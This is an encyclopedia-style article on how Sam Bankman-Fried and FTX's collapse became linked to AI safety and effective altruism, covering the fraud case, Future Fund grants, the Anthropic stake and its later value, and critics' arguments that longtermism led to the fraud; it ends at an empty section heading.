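# Sam Bankman-Fried as a symbol of AI safety in commentary after the FTX collapse

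## Bankman-Fried, FTX and the movements tied to his name

Sam Bankman-Fried is an American former cryptocurrency executive serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Until November 2022 he ran FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and gave away part of his fortune through a charity, the FTX Future Fund. Some of that money went to AI safety, research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. After FTX failed, many writers treated him as a symbol of AI safety and of effective altruism, the charitable movement he belonged to. In 2026 US officials and commentators revived the association in attacks on Anthropic, an AI company he had invested in.

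### FTX, Alameda Research and the missing $8 billion

Bankman-Fried, a graduate of MIT, launched a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017. It made its early profits through arbitrage, buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it at a higher price in Japan. In 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange that held customers' deposits and earned fees when they traded. Alameda was its first customer, and Bankman-Fried controlled both companies. By early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion, according to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026).

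FTX promised customers that their money would be secure and used only for their own trades on the exchange. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) recounts that Bankman-Fried instead moved funds to Alameda and used them for purposes their owners had not authorized. Many customers who thought they were wiring dollars to FTX were paying into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX's software let Alameda withdraw far more than it had deposited. Some of the money went to real estate, political contributions and investments, and some covered Alameda's debts. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive and at times Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified that he had directed her to use customer funds for those debts, according to *The Altruists* (Ghosh, 2026), an article about the Netflix series of that name.

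In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda's solvency depended heavily on FTT, a token issued by FTX. Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its large holding of FTT. The token's price fell, customers withdrew about $5 billion, and FTX halted withdrawals. Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX but backed out after looking at its books. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. At sentencing the trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

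### The criminal case

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022. Ellison pleaded guilty the same month and became a key witness against him. In November 2023 a jury in New York convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

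Bankman-Fried still says he is innocent. On appeal he argued that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that the victims would eventually have recovered their money. A federal appeals court rejected the argument on 12 June 2026, reasoning that the fraud was complete as soon as he transferred customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. The prosecution therefore had to prove that he deceived people to get their money, but not what he wanted it for, so the verdict leaves open whether any moral theory played a part.

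He has also applied for a presidential pardon. He did so in the same week that he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's pardon office lists the request. Hoffman (2026), in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge Who Condemned Him*, writes that the category he chose takes effect only after a sentence has ended, so he may have applied for the wrong kind of clemency.

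In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to review his fraud conviction. The two questions in his petition, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, are whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is constitutional. The government's response is due on 16 December 2026. Ellison, who had received a two-year sentence, left federal custody in January 2026. In September she joined Manifund, a philanthropic funding platform that had received money connected to the FTX Future Fund.

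### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill is one of its founders. Much of its money pays for conventional public health. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, directed $529 million to the charities it recommended in 2021, and the largest recipients worked on malaria, deworming and immunization. EA's career advice included "earning to give", which means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income. The reasoning was that the donations could do more good than the same person could do as a teacher or a doctor.

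Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill defended it in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so preventing human extinction could matter more than almost anything else a donor might do. They therefore concentrate on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. These usually include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

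In the coverage of 2022, AI safety usually meant work on the last of these. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, told *Fortune* readers that the term did not cover racist or sexist software, though they might have assumed it did. Research on harms from systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and labor exploitation, was called AI ethics. Kahn described the split between the two groups as increasingly bitter and thought it unhelpful, since both want AI systems to do what people intend. Not every reporter followed this distinction. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* listed "AI ethics" among the causes that the Future Fund supported, where Kahn wrote of AI safety.

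These groups overlap, but a person can belong to one without belonging to another. A donor can pay for malaria treatment and reject longtermism, a longtermist can spend a career on pandemics, and an engineer can fear an AI catastrophe within a few decades without any view about the distant future. In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimated that the movement's donors gave about $420 million a year, with 44% going to global health, 13% to animal welfare, and 10% each to AI risk and biosecurity. The share for AI risk would therefore be roughly $42 million.

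Research on AI risk is also older than FTX and EA. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and raised the question of how people would keep it under control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies that question, was founded in 2000 under a different name with the aim of speeding up AI, but turned to the risks within a few years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014 with the book *Superintelligence*. In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical problems for machine-learning engineers, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in the way its success is measured. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.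 Bankman-Fried's money therefore cannot have created the field, though it could have changed the field's size or direction in 2022.

### How Bankman-Fried became the movement's best-known donor

As a student, Bankman-Fried planned to work on animal welfare. MacAskill, then also a student, encouraged him to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible and giving it away. Bankman-Fried took a job in finance and later credited earning to give for both that choice and his move into cryptocurrency. He sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, and recruited many of Alameda's first employees from among effective altruists.

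Before him, the movement's most recognizable donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who fund the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Bankman-Fried was far more visible. FTX ran a Super Bowl advertisement with the comedian Larry David, and its name was on a basketball arena in Miami and on baseball umpires' uniforms. He testified in Congress on cryptocurrency regulation. In February 2022 he launched the Future Fund, which observers expected to supply as much as 40% of all longtermist grants from EA donors that year. In April he argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone who wants to do good should aim for very large successes.

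The movement's leaders promoted the connection too. In May 2022 MacAskill published a post on the state of EA funding and named FTX's success as the main news. He estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and wrote that Bankman-Fried "intends to give essentially all of it away", but warned that crypto assets are volatile and hard to value. That October Bankman-Fried told *The New York Times* that he was not liquid enough to set up an endowment, and a month later his fortune was close to zero. He had become the best-known donor largely because of money he had not yet given. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had paid out about $2 billion since 2011, roughly ten times what the Future Fund gave in its nine months.

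### Kahn's article of 15 November 2022

Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, was among the first to tell general readers that the collapse of FTX mattered to AI research. The article, published four days after the bankruptcy filing, opened with Bankman-Fried's financial ties to the field. He had led an investment round in Anthropic, and the Future Fund had pledged grants for AI safety that it could probably no longer honor. The fund's leaders had just resigned, citing doubts about the legitimacy of the business that paid for it.

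Kahn discussed AI safety's ties to effective altruism (EA) as well as the lost money. He wrote that "a fair number" of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and MIRI were effective altruists, or at least shared the movement's belief that AI would bring either a techno-utopia or human extinction. He said the same of several people who financed the laboratories, naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but added that some of these investors were not necessarily in the movement. On this account, the scandal affected AI safety because Bankman-Fried had discredited EA, which the field depended on for recruits, donors and intellectual support.

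Kahn warned that if EA fell into disrepute or broke apart, AI safety might suffer too, because it could have much less money and disillusioned students might choose other work. Kahn noted that many critics in AI ethics would welcome this, since they wanted money and talent to go toward addressing the harms of existing systems. Kahn sympathized with them up to a point and doubted that AI capable of endangering civilization was close, but did not want to be proved wrong when nobody had prepared.

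The article describes overlapping people and beliefs without counting them, and it presents the damage to AI safety as a possibility. It also reports a suspicion that Bankman-Fried had used EA's utilitarian reasoning to justify misconduct. MacAskill replied on Twitter that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He pointed to passages in which he and Toby Ord, another philosopher close to the movement, had told readers not to cause harm now for the sake of a greater good later. Kahn observed that those passages were themselves partly utilitarian, since one reason they gave was that bad publicity would hurt the cause.

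### Four claims about Bankman-Fried and AI safety

Later critics have drawn four conclusions from these ties, often combining several in one paragraph, although each needs its own evidence.

The funding claim is that Bankman-Fried's money shaped what people in AI safety studied or said. Inside Philanthropy reported an early version, a worry that the Future Fund's size would push EA toward its donor's thinking. The claim is true only if researchers or organizations chose topics or reached conclusions that they would not have without his money.

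The doctrine claim is that longtermist or utilitarian ideas led to the fraud or excused it, and people still make it. When Netflix released its drama about FTX in November 2026, Don Wilson, head of the trading firm DRW, complained that it played down the "effective altruist ethos" behind the crimes, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Obamas’ Netflix drama ‘The Altruists’ turns Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud into a love story*. The claim is true only if Bankman-Fried believed these ideas and acted on them when he took the money, and if the ideas, read fairly, favor such conduct. The first condition is in doubt. After the collapse, he told a Vox reporter that his talk of ethics had partly been a way to build a reputation, and Inside Philanthropy concluded that he had never been very committed to EA.

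The judgment claim is that the people around Bankman-Fried who missed the fraud should not be trusted about AI risk. Inside Philanthropy made this point in 2022, predicting that donors would doubt that longtermists could foresee the distant future when they had failed to see what was wrong with their own main funder. The claim holds only if these people overlooked warning signs that a reasonable person in their position would have acted on, and if that failure is good evidence of how well they assess AI risk.

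The motive claim is that ties to Bankman-Fried show that AI safety advocates act from hidden self-interest. It is the most personal of the four claims because it is an attack on the sincerity of people who have not been accused of anything in court. The claim is true only if the advocates stood to gain from their positions, concealed that interest, and took those positions because of it.

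## What FTX paid to AI safety and what became of the money

Published totals for Bankman-Fried's funding of AI safety range from about $20 million to more than $530 million. They differ because some include only grants for AI projects, others include every cause that the FTX Future Fund supported, and the largest includes a purchase of company shares. Several also combine money that FTX's charities had paid with money they had only promised.

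| Total | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | February to June 2022 | Future Fund grants and investments in its "Artificial Intelligence" category |
| $32 million (estimate) | February to August 2022 | Future Fund grants for AI safety |
| $132 million | February to June 2022 | All 262 Future Fund grants and investments, in every cause |
| $160 million | February to 1 September 2022 | All Future Fund commitments, in every cause |
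| $500 million | Late 2021 | Purchase of Anthropic shares |
| More than $530 million | Up to November 2022 | The Anthropic shares, plus grants given or promised to AI organizations |

### The Future Fund's grants

In its first year the Future Fund meant to hand out between $100 million and $1 billion, Fortune (2022) reported after the collapse. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarizing Reuters reporting, says the fund "had spent" this amount, but some of it was probably still unpaid, given the staff's warning in November about unmet commitments.

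AI was one of eleven categories in the fund's accounts, with 76 grants worth $20 million, or 15% of the money. Projects to build up effective altruism received more ($34 million), as did work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). The AI grants averaged about $260,000, roughly half the average for the whole fund.

Most of the AI grants began with people outside the fund's staff. The fund had given more than 100 outside people, whom it called regrantors, budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regrantors and others it had invited to recommend grants accounted for 60 of the 76 AI grants and about $11 million. Another 15, worth $5 million, came from an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The staff initiated only one AI grant, also worth about $5 million. They reviewed the regrantors' choices, typically within 72 hours,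 but mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest. If Bankman-Fried or his staff steered AI research through these grants, they did so mostly by choosing who would hand out the money.

By 1 September the fund had committed $160 million, according to Fortune. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives a higher figure for the same date, adding $50 million from regrantors to $160 million from the staff. That sum probably counts the regrantors' grants twice. The June total of $132 million already included them, and the fund then expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, which would bring the total to $157 million, close to the $160 million announced for September. For ChainCatcher's figure to be right, the fund would have had to commit almost $80 million in under three months, more than half of what it had committed by June.

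The fund committed an estimated $32 million to AI safety alone from February to August 2022, about a fifth of its total commitments. The figure was $20 million in June, so AI grants may have grown quickly over the summer. The estimate may also include safety projects that the fund had put in other categories, such as effective altruism.

### The New York Times figure of $530 million

In December 2022 *The New York Times* gave a much larger figure, reporting in the summary line of *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022) that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had "spent more than $530 million" to counter what they saw as AI's dangers. Readers could easily conclude that researchers had received half a billion dollars in gifts.

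*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that FTX had "given or promised" the money to over 70 AI-related organizations, with $500 million of it, or 94%, going to Anthropic. The others averaged a little over $400,000 each. The Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, which is close to the separate estimate of $32 million. Of the $30 million, $6 million was for problems with large language models, such as their production of misinformation. Cornell University received $1.5 million, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, received $1.25 million.

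Unlike FTX's grants, the $500 million for Anthropic was an investment that gave FTX shares it could later sell, and it went to a company that trains AI models and planned to sell access to them. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company, but it had to pay for the staff and computing power to build its models as well as for safety research. Calling all $500 million AI safety funding therefore means accepting Anthropic's view that building advanced models is part of making AI safe, which many people in the field dispute.

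### What $500 million bought at Anthropic

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn that included Dustin Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried led the next round a few months later. The Chinese business article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", Huxiu, 2026) dates the deal to October 2021 and says that he invested through Alameda. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and had not released its chatbot, Claude. The Future Fund did not yet exist, so the purchase was not part of its giving.

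Anthropic announced in April 2022 that it had completed the $580 million round. The other investors included Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Anthropic had now raised $704 million, of which Bankman-Fried's $500 million made up 71%. His money probably mattered to Anthropic's early growth, though other investors might have replaced him, perhaps more slowly or with less money.

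His share of the funding soon fell, to 43% at most after Anthropic raised a further $450 million in May 2023. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it prepared to list its shares. FTX's $500 million is about 0.35% of that. The listing on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but some of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Counting the whole amount as new capital would lower FTX's share to about 0.22%.

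Both 71% and 0.35% are correct. The 71% figure shows how much Anthropic relied on Bankman-Fried in 2022, when it had few other sources of cash, and 0.35% is his share of all the money the company has raised since its founding. The smaller figure understates his importance, because a young company's first few hundred million dollars can decide whether it survives to raise the rest.

### Whether the shares gave FTX control

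Bankman-Fried's $500 million bought 44.5 million preferred shares in Anthropic, or 13.56% of the company, according to Huxiu. In the days after the bankruptcy, some effective altruists asked whether FTX might hold more than half of the votes, since it had supplied most of the money. Bankman-Fried's stake was too small to outvote the other owners even if every share had carried a vote. It was smaller than FTX's share of the money raised because founders and employees hold stock they did not buy with cash, and investors in a promising company pay a high price for a small part of it.

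In a 2023 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Bankman-Fried was enthusiastic about AI and seemed to care about safety. Amodei said he had nevertheless seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting stock. He added that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had imagined.

Amodei gave the interview after the fraud had become public, so he had an interest in telling the story this way. But a false account would have been risky, because voting rights are part of a share's legal terms, which the bankruptcy estate's lawyers and the eventual buyers all had reason to check. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lends his account some indirect support. It describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners", so Anthropic has continued to take money from large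 investors without giving them votes. However, the document sets out the structure planned for 2026 and does not establish what Bankman-Fried agreed to in 2021.

Investors can also have influence without votes, for example when a company hopes they will invest again. Bankman-Fried may have had some of this influence for about a year, but it would have given him little control, since he could not take back the money he had invested in Anthropic.

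### The sale of the stake in 2024

When FTX failed, the shares passed to its bankruptcy estate. To raise money for creditors, the estate's administrators sold the stake in two parts in 2024, for $884 million in March and $452 million in June. Some accounts give only the March figure, including *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies.

The two sales brought in $1.336 billion, or $30 per share, while Bankman-Fried had paid about $11.23 per share. The proceeds equalled about a sixth of the $8 billion that customers lost. The estate made $836 million more than he had invested, but this profit did not help him on appeal.

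Press accounts have also confused who bought the shares. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that the trading firm Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on them. That was the price of the entire stake, and the same article names other buyers, including the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala, a fund owned by Abu Dhabi's government. The Mubadala vehicle paid about $500 million. The $35 billion in the headline is likewise the approximate value of all the shares FTX had owned, at the top of the price range proposed before the listing.

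### What the stake would be worth today

Anthropic's rise has made the 2024 sale look like a historic mistake, and Bankman-Fried has complained about it. But many estimates of the lost fortune are too high because they ignore dilution. When a company issues new shares, existing owners keep theirs, but each share represents a smaller part of the company. Someone who owns 10 of 100 shares has 10%. If the company then sells 100 new shares to other people, those 10 shares are 5%. The owner is not necessarily poorer, because the company also has the new investors' money.

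EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) illustrates the problem. FTX's stake had already shrunk from 13.56% of Anthropic to 7.84% by 2024, and EconoTimes got $117.6 billion by multiplying 7.84% by a possible company value of $1.5 trillion. The article describes the estimate as "before later dilution", but the headline omits this caveat.

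Anthropic kept issuing shares after 2024. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and in May it raised $65 billion at $965 billion, according to Augment. Those valuations include the new money, so the February investors received about 8% of the company and the May investors about 7%. Together, the two rounds would have cut a 7.84% stake to roughly 6.7%. Other rounds and share issues reduced it much more.

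A better method is to multiply the number of shares by their price. Anthropic listed at $83 a share and closed its first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) used that closing price to value FTX's former holding at $43.28 billion. Dividing that value by the closing price gives 445 million shares, ten times the number FTX had held, so the calculation assumes that Anthropic split each old share into ten. The holding would then be about 2.5% of the company.

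| Date | Price per original share | FTX's former shares as a part of Anthropic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, late 2021 | $11.23 | 13.56% | $500 million |
| Sales, March and June 2024 | $30 | 7.84% at the start of the year | $1.336 billion |
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | $971.70 | About 2.5% | $43.3 billion |

Applying the old 7.84% to the first-day market value would overstate the stake's value at $137 billion, more than three times the $43.3 billion figure. Applying the original 13.56% would give $237 billion. Even $43.3 billion is hypothetical, because it assumes the estate could have made creditors wait more than two years while it risked their money on one young company. None of these figures measures money that AI safety organizations received, although writers in 2026 cited the stake's value when they linked Anthropic to Bankman-Fried.

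### Grants that recipients returned or never received

Anthropic did not have to return the $500 million, because FTX had received shares in exchange and its estate could sell them. Organizations that had accepted grants were in a weaker position. US bankruptcy law allows clawbacks, in which an estate demands the return of payments that the failed company made in the two years before it filed. The estate can do this if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that it gave something of value for it, but a charity usually gives its donors nothing that creditors could use. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it had paid fell within the two years.

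Soon after the collapse, the Alignment Research Center announced, without waiting for a demand, that it would return its $1.25 million, saying the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, repaid far more. In December 2023 it announced a settlement of about $26.8 million with the estate, equal to everything its British and American branches had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Most of these organizations' work, such as career advice and conferences, was broader than AI, so one cannot simply subtract the settlement from the $32 million for AI safety. The estate also pursued the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, for $6.5 million, the sum Nover lists in *Hard Numbers*.

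At least 20 researchers at top universities had been awarded grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had received more than $13 million in total, according to ABI's summary of the Reuters report. Only part of the $13 million was for AI, because the projects covered all the fund's causes. Some researchers had started work and now lacked money they had counted on. Others had the money and were trying to repay it before a court could order them to.

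Charities outside AI safety had similar problems. The news organization ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future, and was expecting further payments in April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune reported that the foundation had put those payments on hold. ProPublica's managers told employees that they would use other money to continue the work. When donors pay in installments, the total of grants awarded can be much larger than the amount recipients receive.

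Other funders replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organizations that had depended on the Future Fund, and recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change or continue their careers. The total support was larger, because Open Philanthropy lists the program's grants to organizations separately. The grants to individuals show that some people had planned their next job around a Future Fund grant.

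### FTX's share of AI safety funding in 2022

The $32 million was a large sum for AI safety at the time. Benjamin Todd's figures for 2021 imply that effective altruist donors gave about $42 million a year to work on AI risk. The Future Fund committed three quarters as much in about six months. FTX supplied about 43% of the combined total for 2022 if other donors gave the same amount as in 2021, and about 28% if they doubled their giving.

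These percentages are rough because they compare FTX's promises, some of which were never paid, with estimates of what others gave. They also leave out the safety research that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind paid for themselves. But a share between a quarter and two fifths is consistent with the earlier forecast of up to 40% for longtermist grants as a whole. This suggests that FTX was one of the largest donors to AI safety that year, but not the only large one. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made a single grant of $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, equal to a third of what the Future Fund is thought to have given the field.

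FTX's role as a funder also lasted less than a year. Its fund did not exist in 2021 and had no more money to give after November 2022. Some organizations relied on it much more heavily than the field as a whole did. The Alignment Research Center, for example, received about five times as much from FTX as the $265,000 it received from Open Philanthropy in March 2022.

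## The claim that longtermism led to the fraud

Many critics looked to Bankman-Fried's beliefs to explain why he took his customers' money. Nine days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the most detailed early case that longtermism led to the fraud.

### Torres's argument

In the *Salon* essay *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) distinguished two versions of longtermism. MacAskill defended the moderate version in *What We Owe the Future*. The radical version puts reducing existential risk above everything else, and Torres found it in papers by Nick Bostrom and in the doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later headed Bankman-Fried's foundation. Torres regarded the moderate version as marketing because MacAskill had said he was most sympathetic to the radical one.

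The argument is aimed at the radical version and has five steps:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of happy people. Bostrom estimated 10^58 digital people, and MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote that there could be 10^45 in the Milky Way alone.
2. Morality is about the total amount of value, so losing that future would be far worse than any harm to people alive today.
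3. Good enough ends justify harmful means.
4. Almost any harm is therefore acceptable if it makes the great future slightly more likely.
5. Bankman-Fried held these views, so he may have thought that fraud was acceptable.

Torres illustrated the fourth step with a hypothetical from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. The CIA tells the US president that an unidentified person in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The president must decide whether to destroy Germany, where about 84 million people live, with nuclear weapons. If extinction would prevent 10^45 future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of 10^39 lives, so the attack appears justified. The same is true even if extinction would prevent only 100 trillion future lives. Häggström meant this as a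 warning against taking such calculations literally, and Torres knew of no longtermist who advocated anything like it.

The first four steps concern what a doctrine would permit, and many philosophers, including some longtermists, share Torres's worry about that. The fifth concerns Bankman-Fried's own reasons, and Torres had much less evidence for it. Bankman-Fried had called himself a utilitarian and had told *The New Yorker* that his "all-in commitment" was to longtermism, never to helping the global poor. These statements are evidence of what he professed, but they don't establish what he was thinking when he moved the money. The essay's subheading states that longtermism "led to fraud", while the text makes the weaker claim that it "may have led him to believe" a little fraud was all right.

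The fifth step also doesn't follow directly from the fourth. Even someone who accepts the whole doctrine has a reason to steal only if stealing is likely to improve the future. A fraud that ruins the main donor to existential-risk work and embarrasses everyone he paid makes it worse. So the argument also needs the premise that Bankman-Fried misjudged the odds or never worked them out.

### Later versions by Wenar, Morris and Torres

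In March 2024, around the time of the sentencing, the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* in *Wired*, with a subtitle about putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) discusses the essay and a reply by the Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Pettigrew reads Wenar as making two main points, that charities effective altruists recommend do harm as well as good and that nobody can be sure which will prevail. Schliesser adds a third, that aid from far away reliably benefits the people who work in aid while distorting local incentives and power. The podcast Philosophically Speaking, on which Wenar presented the essay, describes the essay's subject as our duties to the global poor and to the future.

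These are objections to effective altruism as a guide to giving, and they could be right or wrong regardless of whether Bankman-Fried committed fraud. Schliesser addresses the scandal more directly. He is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, but doubts that this is true of a movement that promoted earning to give and "went all in on SBF".

David Z. Morris, a financial journalist who covered the collapse for CoinDesk, argues in *Stealing the Future* that greed, accident and negligence all played a part, but that the main driver was an "ends justify the means" hubris Bankman-Fried had learned from effective altruism, according to Lawfare's review of the book. In *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, an extract from the book, Morris writes that the movement's focus on measurement led "inexorably" to earning to give, the idea MacAskill sold to Bankman-Fried at their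 first meeting. But the publisher, Repeater Books, says on the book's page that such ideologies "helped cloak" the fraud. That is a different claim, because a belief can hide a crime without having caused it, and it is much easier to find evidence for.

In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris extends the charge to AI safety. TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Morris writes that longtermism gave Bankman-Fried a way to rationalize theft, and that AI leaders now neglect present harms for the sake of an imagined future "in just the same way". The comparison is circular, because Bankman-Fried broke the law and deceived the owners of the money, whereas a researcher who works on future risks instead of present ones has only made a choice that Morris thinks is wrong.

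Torres also put the claim more strongly in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), which states that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried. The argument begins with the lunch in 2012 at which MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give, and it no longer depends mainly on the size of the future. On Torres's account, earning to give means that people should work even for immoral organizations if they donate enough. Torres also accuses the movement's leaders of hypocrisy, citing a $35 million penthouse in the Bahamas and an English manor house that Effective Ventures bought for $18.5 million.

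Effective altruism probably helped lead Bankman-Fried into finance, but many people took the same career advice and did not steal. An account of the fraud has to explain what happened after he chose his career, and expensive houses do not explain that.

### What Bankman-Fried said he believed

Bankman-Fried described his ethics at length in interviews before the collapse. In the 2022 Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and he said yes. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness.

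Three months later he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good". A second billion dollars adds little to a rich person's own life, so he has reason to avoid large gambles, but if he gives the money away, the second billion can help as many people as the first. The host, Rob Wiblin, described a bet with equal chances of turning $10 billion into $20 billion or nothing. Wiblin said the bet would be madness for someone spending the money on himself but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He said he had started FTX on the same reasoning, when he gave it only a 20% chance of any success.

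The movement praised this attitude. An introduction to the interview, quoted in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, called it a "totally rational but rarely seen high-risk approach to philanthropy". Bankman-Fried expected it to produce failures too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he guessed that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and "maybe least successful". After the collapse, 80,000 Hours added a note above the transcript of its interview with him, withdrawing its endorsement.

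Cowen tested the same idea with a more extreme bet. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first checked that the new Earth would be a real addition, not a place people would have settled anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but agreed to set that aside. Cowen objected that repeated play would gamble humanity out of existence. "Not necessarily", Bankman-Fried answered, since it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

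Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance that anything survives is multiplied by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the average outcome is 22% better than the start, but that average comes entirely from a one-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and in every other case nothing is left. A risk-neutral person, who judges a gamble only by its average result, would accept each new round, and anyone who does so forever is certain to lose everything. According to The Ringer, a character in the Netflix series about FTX says that going all in every time is "the mathematically optimal strategy". It does give the highest average over any fixed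 number of rounds, but a gambler who wanted steady growth would stake only 2% of the total at these odds.

The exchange became notorious, and Cowen posted it again in the month of the sentencing, in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). It is good evidence that Bankman-Fried would defend extreme risks in principle, but he was responding to a thought experiment about welfare, not a question about his company.

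It is weaker evidence about theft. The case for risk-neutral giving depends on the money belonging to the donor and going to others. FTX's customers were private individuals, and losing their savings hurt them much more than gaining the same amount would have helped. By Wiblin's reasoning, nobody should have gambled on their behalf as though they were risk-neutral. A blog post by Ellison, which Vice quoted after the collapse, also assumed that gamblers were risking their own money. She endorsed double-or-nothing coin flips because "your downside is bounded at your entire net worth". Once Alameda was using customers' deposits, most of the downside fell on other people.

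### What the court heard about his ethics

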